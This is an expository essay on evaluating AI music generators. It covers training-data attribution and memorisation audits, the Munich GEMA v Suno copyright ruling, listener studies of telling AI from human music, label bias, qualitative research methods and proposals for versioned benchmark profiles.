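A benchmark of copying would be better if it used songs whose origins the researchers control. They could ask musicians to write one set of songs from a given melody and another set without hearing it, then test whether listeners can tell which songs were based on the melody. This would measure how well listeners detect dependence, but courts would still have to decide how much dependence is acceptable.

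### Searching for similar training music

AI models make that kind of control possible because a researcher can choose the training music. In *TRUEMUSE*, Yu and Liu (2026) further trained copies of three existing music generators on small sets of clips. Each set represented a melody, an instrument, a musician or a genre, with one clip for a melody and three or six for the others. The models then generated 95,456 samples from prompts that varied the style or setting, such as a request for the melody as a rock arrangement.

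The test was to find the source clips again. For each generated sample, a program searched a collection that included 228,000 unrelated ten-second clips and ranked them by the similarity of their embeddings. The score is the share of the source clips that appeared in the top ten:

| What the source clips had in common | Share found in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Instrument | 46.5% |
| Musician | 30.5% |
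| Melody | 23.9% |
| Genre | 10.1% |

This is far better than chance, but a search that misses most of the sources would be a poor basis for paying musicians. The task was also easy compared with tracing the output of a commercial system, since each model's final training used at most six clips. Increasing the number of clips from three to six lowered the average share found from 30.9 to 21.0 per cent.

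The results also depended on the embedding. One version of MERT, a network trained on music, found 39.7 per cent of the sources, while a network trained to compress audio found 12.9 per cent. The generator made a larger difference, with 48.7 per cent of sources found for Stable Audio Open and 14.0 per cent for AudioLDM2. Yu and Liu suggest that Stable Audio Open's outputs stay closer to the clips it was trained on.

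Some of the failures may not come from flaws in the search program. The researchers know which clips went into the training, but not how much each one affected a given sample. A model might fail to learn the melody it was supposed to learn. And if a model learns jazz in general from three jazz clips, its output shouldn't resemble those three more than it resembles thousands of other jazz recordings. The low score for genre is partly to be expected when a model imitates a style without copying a work.

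### Estimating influence

Influence estimates address the causal question of how the output would change if a song had not been in the training data. The obvious method is to remove the song, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for millions of songs would take far too much computation, so programs approximate the answer from gradients, which describe how each song and each output would change the model's internal settings.

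Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, checked whether such estimates depend on the output at all. They correlated the scores a method gives to the training music for different outputs. A value near 1 means the method selects almost the same music for every output.

Some methods failed this check completely on an audio model trained in three stages. For the middle stage, the average correlation was 0.997 for the Grad-Cos method and 0.991 for TRAK. A musician whose song topped such a list would be credited with influencing nearly everything. Among the other methods, the lowest correlation at the first stage was 0.012, but that method's correlation rose to 0.663 at the last stage, so a method that passes in one part of a model may fail in another.

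ARIA also tests rhythm, harmony and timbre separately, checking whether the 300 highest-scoring tracks are more alike in each than a random group of 300. The middle stage of Grad-Cos had the highest score for timbre, at 29.6 standard deviations above the random groups. This is not strong evidence, because the method was returning the same tracks for every output. Removing the shared part of the ranking lowered the score to −7.6.

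Even a valid result from this test would be indirect evidence, because the test compares the selected tracks with each other, not with the output. If those tracks have similar guitar sounds, that doesn't show that the output got its guitar sound from them.

Han and colleagues also tested their checks on a piano model small enough to retrain many times on different parts of its data. TRAK's estimates predicted the effects of retraining best, but with a correlation of only 0.318. Han and colleagues state that all four of their reliability measures ranked the four methods in the same order as the retraining test, but in their table only two do, including the correlation between outputs. This partial agreement is still useful, though four methods are too few to establish that the checks can replace retraining.

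A song that seems to influence every output may really do so. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, therefore divide each influence score into a part common to all outputs, a part common to a group of outputs and a part specific to one. Suppose a training song has these scores for four outputs, the first two of which form one group and the last two another:

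| Output | Score | Common to all | Common to the group | Specific to this output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |

The song's average score is 5, which is the part common to all the outputs. The first group averages 2 points above that and the second group 2 points below, and any remaining difference is specific to the individual output. Output 1 has the highest score, 8, but only one of those points is specific to it.

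Across four models and nine versions of the estimates, the common part made up between 1 and 65 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with about 0.2 per cent expected by chance. It also reflected the clips' real influence on the models. When the researchers retrained the models without the tenth of the training clips that had the highest common scores, the original outputs became less likely than when they removed a random tenth. They checked this for two of the estimation methods and got similar results for the group and specific parts.

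The common part matters for payment, because a musician whose recordings improve everything a model makes has a reasonable claim to a share of all its revenue. Someone judging whether one particular song is derivative needs the specific part, and the common part is a distraction.

### Recording what went in

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by recording which music the system uses for each output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, describe MixAudio, which generates separate instrumental parts, known as stems, from recordings instead of a text prompt. A short recording guides the timbre and playing style of each stem, and existing parts of the track can guide the harmony. The system logs both inputs.

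A log can show that a recording was used as input, but not that it changed the result, so the researchers swapped one recording at a time and kept the other the same. When they replaced the recording that guided timbre, the new stem's similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 typical of a stem and its own input. When they replaced the music that guided harmony, the correlation with the new harmony rose from 0.00 to 0.21, while the timbre barely changed. Some of the change in harmony may have come from the key and beat information that the generator receives, which the second swap also replaced. Together, the swaps are good evidence that the inputs affect the output.

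The log would still omit a song the model had memorised in training. To look for such cases, Kim and colleagues searched the training data for matches to 994 generated stems. Four search programs flagged 171 stems, and three of the authors listened to each one. They found 32 reproductions. In 31 of these, the match was a second copy of the recording that had guided the stem, so the right owner was already in the log. The remaining stem reproduced a recording that wasn't in the log. The model reproduced that recording in all eight attempts with the same inputs, and in none of eight when the researchers removed the music that guided harmony.

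The audit also shows how much a claim of "no memorisation" depends on the detector:

| Detector | Stems flagged | Confirmed reproductions found, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA, built to recognise versions of a piece | 59 | 29 |
| CLEWS, built for a similar purpose | 60 | 22 |
| CLAP, a general audio embedding | 56 | 1 |
| Exact matching of the model's audio codes | 4 | 0 |

A developer who relied on exact matching would have reported no reproductions. Even with musicDNA, half the flagged stems were false positives, so people still had to listen to them.

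Nearly all the authors work for Neutune, the company that built both MixAudio and musicDNA, and the listeners who supplied the ground truth were authors too. They heard only flagged stems, so they may have missed reproductions that no program flagged. The audit also left out bass, drums and singing. The lack of singing is serious because other researchers have got models to reproduce training songs by giving them the original lyrics.

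### GEMA's case against Suno

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, used the same approach in court. It sued Suno, a US company whose generator makes complete songs, over six works including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". According to the judgment of the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times.

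On 31 July 2026 the court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. They considered themselves able to judge both as average listeners and as people reasonably familiar with music. They examined details such as bass figures and upbeats but did not require an exact match, and decided that changes such as a minor sixth in place of a major sixth did not stop a listener from recognising the original.

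The judges inferred from these matches that Suno's model had memorised the songs, and held that storing them in the model was itself a form of copying. They compared this to storing a song as an MP3 file, which also discards detail. They rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. They said two US rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta were different because no similar outputs had appeared in those cases. The judgment is not final.

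The inference is stronger than it would be between two human songwriters, because the songs were undisputedly in the training data and the prompts didn't describe the tunes. A control would make it more convincing. GEMA chose the most striking result for each song, and Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so the example for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" was the best of up to 352 recordings. Lyrics also constrain a melody a little, since they fix which syllables carry the stress. As a control, GEMA could have entered the lyrics of songs released after the model's training, the same number of times, and counted how often the tunes resembled the originals.

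The number of prompts doesn't measure how rarely the model copies, either. PPC Land reports that the disputed version of "Atemlos" took 176 attempts, but GEMA argued that its other attempts had also produced infringing songs and that it had picked the clearest example. Someone would have to judge every recording to calculate how often the model copies.

Other European cases leave the law unsettled. GEMA also won against OpenAI in Munich in November 2025, but Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that an appeal is pending. Also in November 2025, the High Court of England and Wales found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images. That finding concerned the contents of the model, so it didn't set a test for how similar an output must be to infringe copyright.

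### The American cases

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its competitor Udio in the United States in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. These settlements produced no ruling on similarity.

The record companies sued as owners of recordings, and US copyright in a recording covers only the actual recorded sounds. A soundalike made from scratch does not infringe it, however close it is. The melody and lyrics have a separate copyright, for which juries apply the lay listener test. If Suno generated the tune of a famous song with a new voice and new instruments, the songwriter might have a claim over the output even if the record company had none. For the record company, the resemblance would mainly be evidence that Suno had copied the recording to train its model.

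## Whether knowing the author changes the judgement

A court needs to know where a song came from to decide whether it was copied, but a listener may not need to know this to decide whether it is good. Some researchers ask people to guess whether a person or a machine made a piece. Others tell people who made it, sometimes falsely, and check whether this changes their ratings.

### Guessing whether a person or a machine made it

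The guessing test is often called a musical Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. A music system passes if listeners do no better than chance at telling its pieces from human ones.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of quality. A model that imitated beginners' home recordings could pass every time with music as bad as theirs, and a system that invented a wonderful new style would probably fail. Lerch and colleagues likewise object that these tests conflate indistinguishability from human music with aesthetic success. A developer might even improve a system's pass rate by adding mistakes. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), listeners seemed to treat irregularities as a sign of authenticity, and one praised the "tiny flaws" that made a piece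 feel alive.

Listeners can score poorly even when they hear a difference between the pieces. In that study, only 13.7 per cent of the listeners who weren't given labels correctly identified the sources of two calm pieces. About 80 per cent took the human piece for AI and 76 per cent took the AI piece for human, so they could evidently hear a difference, but most drew the wrong conclusion from it.

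Small tests also miss real differences. Suppose listeners can pick the AI song from a pair 65 per cent of the time, and a researcher tests 20 of them on one pair each. At least 15 must answer correctly for the result to be statistically significant, which would happen only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the researcher would find no significant difference from guessing, even though listeners do better than chance.

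Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a larger test with 308 listeners. Each heard four pairs of songs, with one human song and one AI song that a user had shared on Reddit in each pair. Two pairs were random, and two came from a set of ten that the researchers had chosen because the songs sounded similar. Listeners could name either song as the AI one, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". They named one song in 57 per cent of answers. Of those answers, 53 per cent were right for random pairs and 66 per cent for similar pairs. Across all answers, listeners correctly identified the AI song about a third of the time.

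The 53 per cent is not significantly better than guessing, but it is based on roughly 350 answers, so the true rate could be as high as 58 per cent. Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity makes AI songs easier to identify, perhaps because fewer irrelevant differences distract the listener. The evidence for this is weaker in their fuller model than in their headline test. When the model allows for some pairs being easier than others, the effect of similarity has a p-value of 0.10.

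### The 97 per cent headline

The best-known result of this kind comes from a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer in October 2025. Deezer (2025) announced that 97 per cent of people "can't tell the difference" between fully AI-generated and human-made music, and Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) repeated the claim. Participants listened to three tracks, two by AI and one by people. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

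In *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, the journalist Terrence O'Brien explains that participants failed unless they labelled all three tracks correctly. Someone guessing at random would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and fail 87.5 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of participants succeeded. An inability to hear the difference would not explain a result so far below chance unless something about the task or the tracks also pushed people towards wrong answers.

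Deezer's announcement gives neither the answer options nor the results for each track, and several patterns would produce a figure near 3 per cent or lower:

| How people answer | Share who get all three right |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each track | 12.5% |
| Pick at random from "AI", "human" and "don't know" | 3.7% |
| Are right 80% of the time on two tracks and 5% on the third | 3.2% |
| Give all three tracks the same label | 0% |

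In the third row, people are right about 55 per cent of individual tracks, slightly better than chance, yet almost all of them fail. One misleading track could therefore account for most of the headline. O'Brien got the tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person got all three right, and 43 per cent of the individual judgements were correct. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but several told him they had called one song human because it sounded so obviously AI that they suspected a trap.

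People in the survey did badly on these three tracks, but that result can't establish how often they would be wrong about AI music in general. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result because it promotes its own tool for detecting AI tracks.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports a second survey, from November 2026, in which 80 per cent of people wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among streaming users, 74 per cent thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of 57 per cent of the 53,000 people who joined it from other services that October. These are different groups of people, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure how many are mistaken. The 57 per cent also depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. If the detector wrongly flagged one human track in 1,000,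 it would flag at least one track in 39 per cent of collections of 500 human tracks.

### The same work under different labels

People often like music they believe a human made. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) asked one group of listeners to guess who had made each of a set of AI tracks. A track's average rating for seeming human correlated at 0.78 with how much people liked it. People might like a track more because they believe a human made it, or they might assume a human made any track they like. To separate these explanations, researchers keep the work the same and change only the label saying who made it.

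The largest set of such experiments is on writing. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, mostly using stories and poems by ChatGPT. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. A magazine summary, *The authenticity penalty*, puts the effect at 0.24 standard deviations and reports that it was negative and significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 57 per cent of the time a reader told that a person wrote the text would rate it higher than a reader told that AI did. The effect is small, but nothing the researchers tried reliably removed it, including changing the story's perspective and giving the AI human traits.

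*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments on pictures. An AI label had a small negative effect on liking, emotion and how people perceived features such as colour, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in the work. The effects varied widely between studies. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger among older people and in online experiments, and nearly disappeared in some settings. Many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which is not how most artists use it.

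The evidence for music is more mixed. Stammer and colleagues tested 178 listeners with 76 instrumental tracks generated by Suno and Stable Audio. One group was told that the tracks were AI-generated, another that they came from film soundtracks, and a third that some were human and some AI. On a five-point scale, average liking was 2.88 in the AI-label group, 3.18 in the soundtrack group and 2.87 in the group that had to guess. After the researchers allowed for differences between listeners and between songs, the advantage of the soundtrack label was 0.21 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.43.

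Stammer and colleagues describe the remaining effect as not meaningful and give more weight to listeners' attitudes to AI. But the interval includes both zero and the original difference of 0.30, so the result is inconclusive. The soundtrack label may also have raised ratings for reasons unrelated to human authorship, since it suggests a professional production and a dramatic scene. The choice of generator made a larger difference than the label, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 points above Stable Audio's.

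In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026), participants were less likely to imagine a story while listening to a piece if it was labelled as AI rather than human (an average of 0.50, compared with 0.57), whether a human or an AI had composed it. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Other studies found no effect on liking, or found one only for some music. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes a study in which Suqi Chia and colleagues randomly labelled the same AI pop songs as human or AI for 64 students, and found no bias. Assuming half the students saw each label, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect as small as the one found for writing. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, cites experiments in which the AI label lowered liking for classical excerpts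 but not consistently for electronic music, possibly because people expect electronic music to involve machines. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of consumers preferred human music in the abstract, but rated the same song equally highly under either label after hearing it. They were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse the AI version.

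### Is the label a bias?

On one view, these effects are a bias. The sounds or words are the same, so the work is equally good, and a judge who changes her rating is responding to an irrelevant fact. On the other view, a work is partly an achievement, which nobody can judge without knowing what was done. The philosopher Denis Dutton defended the second view in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) with the example of a very fast piano recording. A listener who learns that an engineer sped up the tape has good reason to admire it less, although it sounds the same.

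Forgery is the classic test of whether authorship should affect judgement. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius called *The Supper at Emmaus* Vermeer's masterpiece. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren had painted it, and its reputation collapsed after he confessed in 1945. If a painting's quality depends only on how it looks, critics were wrong either before the confession or after it, and many had probably been admiring Vermeer's name. If quality also depends on what the artist achieved, an honest critic might change her mind on learning that the painter hadn't developed this way of painting but had imitated it more than 260 years after Vermeer's death.

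Forgery is an imperfect comparison for AI music, because much of what is wrong with a forgery is the deception, and an openly labelled AI song deceives nobody. But forgery does show that people can learn to tell apart works that once seemed indistinguishable. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in *Languages of Art* (1968) that once experts knew which paintings were van Meegeren's, they learned to see differences they had missed. Listeners fooled by an AI song in 2026 may likewise find it easy to recognise as AI in a few years.

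Arthur Danto, another American philosopher, ruled out even that possibility by imagining objects that nobody could ever tell apart. In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), he describes a row of identical red canvases. One depicts the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a witty Moscow landscape called *Red Square*, and another is just a canvas primed with red paint. The primed canvas isn't witty, though it looks the same as the landscape, so at least some of a work's qualities depend on its history, as they do in Walton's account of artistic categories.

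Danto's example is strong evidence against the claim that only a work's surface can matter, but it doesn't show that a work by a machine must be worse. A person who prompts a generator for a bossa nova and chooses one version as a joke about lift music gives it a meaning that the audio alone lacks. Origin seems to matter more for some works than others. A song about a parent's death may lose something if nobody behind it has ever been bereaved, but the origin of pleasant background guitar matters much less.

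Label experiments can't settle this dispute, because they show that people respond to a work's origin, not whether they should. But they do cast doubt on how carefully people judge achievement. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues took five prize-winning stories by people and told some readers that AI had written them, and others that a person had written them with AI. Each label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points. Readers who were weighing achievement would presumably give a person who used AI more credit than they would give AI alone. In another of the experiments, the AI label lowered ratings of creativity by 0.20 points but ratings of effort by 1.23, which suggests that readers were reacting largely to effort. Effort is a poor substitute for achievement, because a work can take a long time and still be dull.

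### When to hide the author

The two views agree more about benchmarks than about art. If a benchmark compares only AI systems, a machine made every output, so even someone who values achievement has little reason to tell listeners which system made which clip. Hiding the names, as the voting sites do, keeps a brand's fame from influencing votes. Telling listeners that every clip is AI-generated could also distort the ranking if the label hurts a system that specialises in classical music more than one that specialises in electronic music.

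When human works are included, the views conflict over whether the test should be blind. It should be if only the sound matters, but if achievement matters too, evaluators can't judge it without knowing how each work was made. The label "AI" is not enough, because it covers both a single prompt and months of writing, selecting and editing. In Wendel's survey, 54 per cent of people think it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45 per cent accept the use of AI to produce, mix or master one, which suggests that the public also draws such distinctions.

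Listeners still wonder who or what made the music when the label is withheld. In Stammer and colleagues' experiment, listeners who had to guess liked the music no more than those who knew it was AI. The organiser of a blind test should therefore avoid mentioning AI beforehand and ask afterwards what each listener believed.

An organiser who wants both kinds of judgement can randomly assign listeners to a blind group and an informed group, and publish the two sets of scores separately. Asking the same people to rate a work before and after they learn its origin takes fewer listeners, but some may change their rating because they think the researcher expects it. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs the blind score, while a record company deciding whether to release an openly labelled AI song needs the informed one, since people who enjoy such a song may still be reluctant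 to recommend it.

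## Qualitative assessment by several groups, and how it combines with metrics

Listeners in both blind and informed tests hear only finished music. A composer who has to turn a generator's output into a film cue learns things a listener can't, such as whether the system can change the bass line without rewriting the melody. A songwriter whose recordings were used to train the system will have other concerns. Researchers study these experiences mainly through qualitative assessment, in which they collect what people say and do and analyse it for themes and reasons instead of reducing it to a score.

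### Who can judge what

Lerch and colleagues separate the evaluation of a system's output from the evaluation of its use. They argue that a model may produce excellent music and still have little value for making music if people find it unusable. Other groups have a stake in a system without either using it or listening to it for pleasure:

| Group | What they are well placed to judge | What they usually can't tell |
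|---|---|---|
| Listeners | Whether the music is enjoyable, moving or tiresome | How much human work went into it |
| Composers and performers | Whether ideas develop and parts are playable | How it strikes people without training |
| Producers | Whether the output fits into a mix and a working day | Whether the public will like the result |
| Commissioning clients | Whether the music serves the film, advert or game | What it is like to edit |
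| Rights holders | Whether they recognise their own work, and what terms they would accept | How much their work influenced an output that doesn't resemble it |
| Communities whose music the system imitates | Whether the style is right and the use respectful | Whether the system suits other styles |

People within a group can also want different things. *Human-AI Music Creation* (2023) treated six creators as separate cases, including a film and video game composer, a sound artist and a DJ, and examined how each one's work affected their use of AI. A good loop might be enough for a DJ but not for a film composer, who needs the mood to change with the scene.

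In *A safe, responsible and profitable ecosystem of music*, Campos Valverde and Kaye (2026) found that music companies were also divided over generative AI. Some wanted protection and stressed the technology's harms, while others wanted investment and lower costs. Musicians' unions and trade bodies mostly looked for a compromise. An organiser who invites one record company to represent "the industry" will therefore hear only one of several positions.

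### How researchers collect and analyse comments

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher asks everyone the same main questions but follows up on unexpected answers. If a composer says that a generator "fights" her, the researcher can ask when this last happened and what she did next. Interviews take a long time, but *Musicians’ ethical concerns about AI* draws on in-depth interviews with 43 musicians.

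A think-aloud session shows what people do as well as what they remember. The musician describes her thoughts while she works, and the researcher records her voice and the screen without helping. The method suits software better than music, because it is hard to talk and listen closely at the same time. She can instead work in silence and then comment on the recording.

Diaries cover longer periods. After each session, the user notes what she was trying to make, what she kept and why she stopped. A diary can show that a tool excited the user at first but that she abandoned it by the second week, which a single session wouldn't show. People forget to fill diaries in, so it helps to compare them with the software's log of when they used it.

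Free-text comments after a rating are the cheapest method and can come from hundreds of people, but researchers cannot ask a rater what they meant by a word like "soulless".

The researcher can then analyze the comments using thematic analysis, a widely used method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described in 2006. She reads everything, attaches short labels, or codes, to the relevant passages, and groups related codes into themes. She might code "The solo never lands" as "no resolution" and "it just stops" as "abrupt ending", and group both codes under a theme about lack of direction. Finally, she checks each theme against the original comments and splits or drops any that don't fit.

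A second person can code some of the same comments independently. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 comments complains about repetition. Both say yes to 20 comments and no to 70, and each says yes to five that the other rejects. They agree on 90 per cent, but they would often agree by chance because most comments have nothing to do with repetition. Each coder says yes 25 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

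kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73

That is reasonably good agreement, and the ten disputed comments show where the coders need a clearer definition. Braun and Clarke have since argued against using such figures to judge quality, because they see coding as an interpretation that another researcher needn't share. Their objection is reasonable when the aim is a rich account of a few people's experience, but weaker when the researcher wants to count complaints about repetition, since the count should not depend on the coder.

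### What 32 progressive metal fans heard

In *Between the AI and Me*, Sarmento, Loth and Barthet (2024) combined ratings with comments to study progressive metal, a genre known for unusual time signatures and difficult guitar parts. They recruited 26 fans from a Reddit forum and six from their own university department. Each fan rated 60 clips of 15 seconds, ten from each of six groups. Two groups were human-composed progressive metal and rock. The other four came from AI models for the same two genres. For each genre, the researchers chose one group of AI clips at random and picked what they considered the best clips for the other.

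The models wrote guitar tablature, which shows which string and fret to play. The researchers used the same software instruments for every clip and told the fans to judge the composition and ignore the sound. The fans used seven-point scales to rate their agreement with statements such as "I like this composition" and "This composition was generated using AI". After the last clip, they explained in writing how they had told the genres apart and recognised AI.

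The fans liked the human progressive metal significantly more than the music in any of the four AI groups. But the researchers concluded that the fans could not reliably tell AI from human music, and that hand-picking made little clear difference to how much they liked a clip.

The published statistics probably understate the differences the fans heard. Some of the p-values for comparisons between groups are as high as 14.4, although a p-value can't exceed 1. This is probably because the paper multiplies each p-value by 15 to correct for making 15 comparisons per question. It also seems to divide the 0.05 significance threshold by 15, to 0.0033, which makes the same correction twice. With only one correction, the fans' ratings of whether a clip was AI-generated differ significantly in six of the eight comparisons between human and AI groups, instead of three. The difference in liking between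 hand-picked and random AI progressive metal also becomes significant.

People often like music they know, which may explain part of the preference for human music. The human clips came from published songs, and fans said they already knew the music in 345 of the 1,920 responses. Sarmento and colleagues excluded these responses when they analysed guesses about AI, but they don't report doing so when they analysed liking. If nearly all of the 345 responses were to human clips, fans recognised the song in about half of their responses to those clips.

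The comments show how a metric that rewards complexity could mislead a developer. Complexity was the leading sign of progressive metal, with 40 coded remarks, but some fans also said that AI clips had too much complexity or the wrong kind. They wanted "clear and distinct ideas glued together". The most common complaint about supposed AI clips, also with 40 coded remarks, was that something felt "off", such as a bass line that made no sense. Both figures count remarks, not people.

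Sarmento and colleagues say that the fans described AI compositions more negatively than human ones. The answers can't quite establish this, because the researchers asked fans what had made them identify clips as AI. The fans were therefore describing clips they believed were AI, including human ones they had misjudged, and their answers may partly reflect what they expect of AI. A comment box after each clip would have let the researchers compare complaints about clips that were actually AI with complaints about human ones.

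### One evaluator and eight systems

A listening study can't show what happens when someone tries to build a track from generated material. *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems* (Dadman, Bremdal and Bergsland, 2025) tested eight open-source systems, including MusicGen and Magenta Studio, on composition, arrangement and sound design. A single evaluator ran the tests in February and March 2024.

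The evaluation began with documentation of what input each system takes, how hard it is to install and what hardware it needs. The researchers didn't score these features because scores for things like hardware would soon be out of date. The evaluator then worked much as a producer would, generating material, choosing what to keep and editing it. While working, the evaluator took notes and scored each system from 1 to 5 on criteria such as usability, speed, stylistic accuracy, and how well it worked with a digital audio workstation, the software producers use to record, edit and mix.

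Dadman and colleagues found that the systems were more useful for supplementing a producer's skills than for replacing them. The systems had trouble maintaining a theme and structure, and were hard to steer. These findings are plausible for the tools of early 2024, but they are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

The researchers describe the notes as a way to form hypotheses and the scores as a way to assess them. With one evaluator, the scores can't properly assess the hypotheses. Someone annoyed by a system will write a negative note and give a low score, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. The evaluator could also take the steps in any order and add new ones. This is realistic, since producers work in different ways, but it makes the scores hard for another laboratory to reproduce. Dadman and colleagues present the study as a preliminary to larger ones, and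 its list of criteria is probably more useful than its scores.

### Showing users similar songs

In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) directly compared musicians, media makers and music consumers. They built a tool that shows users of a music generator which training songs are most similar to the music it has just made, along with material about the artists. Twenty-six people across the three groups tried it in 30-minute sessions.

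The researchers wanted to see how people reacted when an output reproduced a training song, when it was merely similar to one, and when it resembled no particular song. Generators copy so rarely that not everyone would have encountered all three cases in half an hour. The researchers therefore staged the results, a method called Wizard of Oz, even though the tool worked.

Participants were overwhelmingly positive about the tool, which encouraged them to engage more deeply with the music behind their outputs. The groups also differed in how they would use it. A listening test would not have revealed this, because people were not responding to the sound of the clip.

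The participants' enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, because they were trying a new tool in a study run by the people who built it, and the staging made copies much more common than in ordinary use. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had only eight or nine people, so differences between them are a good reason for a larger study but can't be used to estimate what most musicians think. The tool also identifies similar songs, which, as earlier work on influence found, did not necessarily affect the output.

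### What comments add to scores

Interviews are most valuable before a questionnaire is written, because they can change its questions. Row and Fazekas interviewed professional composers about a new model that generates variations on existing music. The composers raised concerns about trust, transparency and ethics, so the researchers made the model's results easier to trace and explain. A test of only the variations' quality would not have covered these concerns.

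Comments can also explain why ratings split. Dadman and colleagues describe a study of Jimi Hendrix's music in which one listener heard a run of notes as a military bugle call, another heard it as a melody dissolving, and a third heard it as a hand moving across the fingerboard. If half of a panel rates a passage 6 out of 7 and the other half rates it 2, written reasons like those in the Human Creativity Benchmark might show that one half heard a quotation and the other an exercise.

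Qualitative assessment can also test whether a metric measures what it should. In the progressive metal study, fans often named repetition as a sign of AI, yet they did not rate human rock as significantly less repetitive than any of the AI groups. Sarmento and colleagues suggest that the kind of repetition may matter more than the amount. A developer who relied only on a count of repeated bars, and treated a lower count as an improvement, would probably remove good choruses along with dull loops.

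This check works for any metric. The organiser picks the clips on which the metric and the listeners disagree most, and asks the listeners to explain their ratings. Suppose a bossa nova clip gets a low score for audio quality but high ratings from listeners. If they say it is noisy but they love the tune, the metric may be working correctly. If they say the worn-tape sound is the best thing about it, the metric is counting a style as a fault.

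Finally, people notice effects that nobody thought to score. Dadman and colleagues ended up proposing three further criteria: whether a system helps users discover things they weren't looking for, whether it strikes the right balance between helping and taking over, and how well it adapts. A later study could turn each of these into a rating, but somebody had to notice them first, and a fixed questionnaire gives people little chance to do that.

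### Lerch's alternative to the leaderboard

Alexander Lerch, the music technology researcher who led the survey of evaluation methods, wants to change how the field organises its metrics. Lerch, in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), identifies four failures in present practice:

- Validity: automatic metrics often fail to measure the musical qualities they are meant to measure.
- Leaderboards: a single score encourages developers to overfit to it and hides trade-offs.
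- Comparability: papers use different datasets, features and metrics, so nobody can compare their results.
- Governance: the field has no shared process for updating benchmarks as models change.

He proposes separating three choices that a score such as Fréchet Audio Distance combines: the reference music, the features that represent it and the formula for the distance. A "reference benchmark profile" would fix all three for a particular use, such as music for advertisements, and carry a version number. Researchers could then compare results from two papers that used version 2 of the advertising profile, without claiming that the profile also suits jazz.

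Each profile would combine interpretable features, such as tempo and timbre, with embeddings from networks such as CLAP or MERT. If an embedding showed that a system had moved away from the reference music, the tempo and timbre figures might help explain how. The results would appear as several scores on a radar chart, one per axis. A consortium of institutions and community members would approve, revise and retire the profiles.

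This would help comparability and governance most. Several scores also make trade-offs visible, though a developer can still train a model to improve all of them. A plain table avoids a problem with radar charts, where the area of the shape depends on the order of the axes. On a chart with four axes, scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 enclose an area of 18, but the same scores in the order 5, 1, 5 and 1 enclose only 10.

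Lack of validity is the hardest of the four failures to fix, and the proposal addresses it least. The reference data, features and distances are all computational, so a profile could be stable and well governed but still unrelated to what listeners hear. The consortium could fix this by approving a profile only after its makers have tested it with the people it concerns. For advertising music, those people include both the clients who commission it and the people who hear it.

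### A design for game music

Suppose a studio is making a game set in an imaginary Brazilian port. It needs background music that is calm while players explore and tense when they are in danger, and it has to choose between two generators, A and B. All figures in this example are invented.

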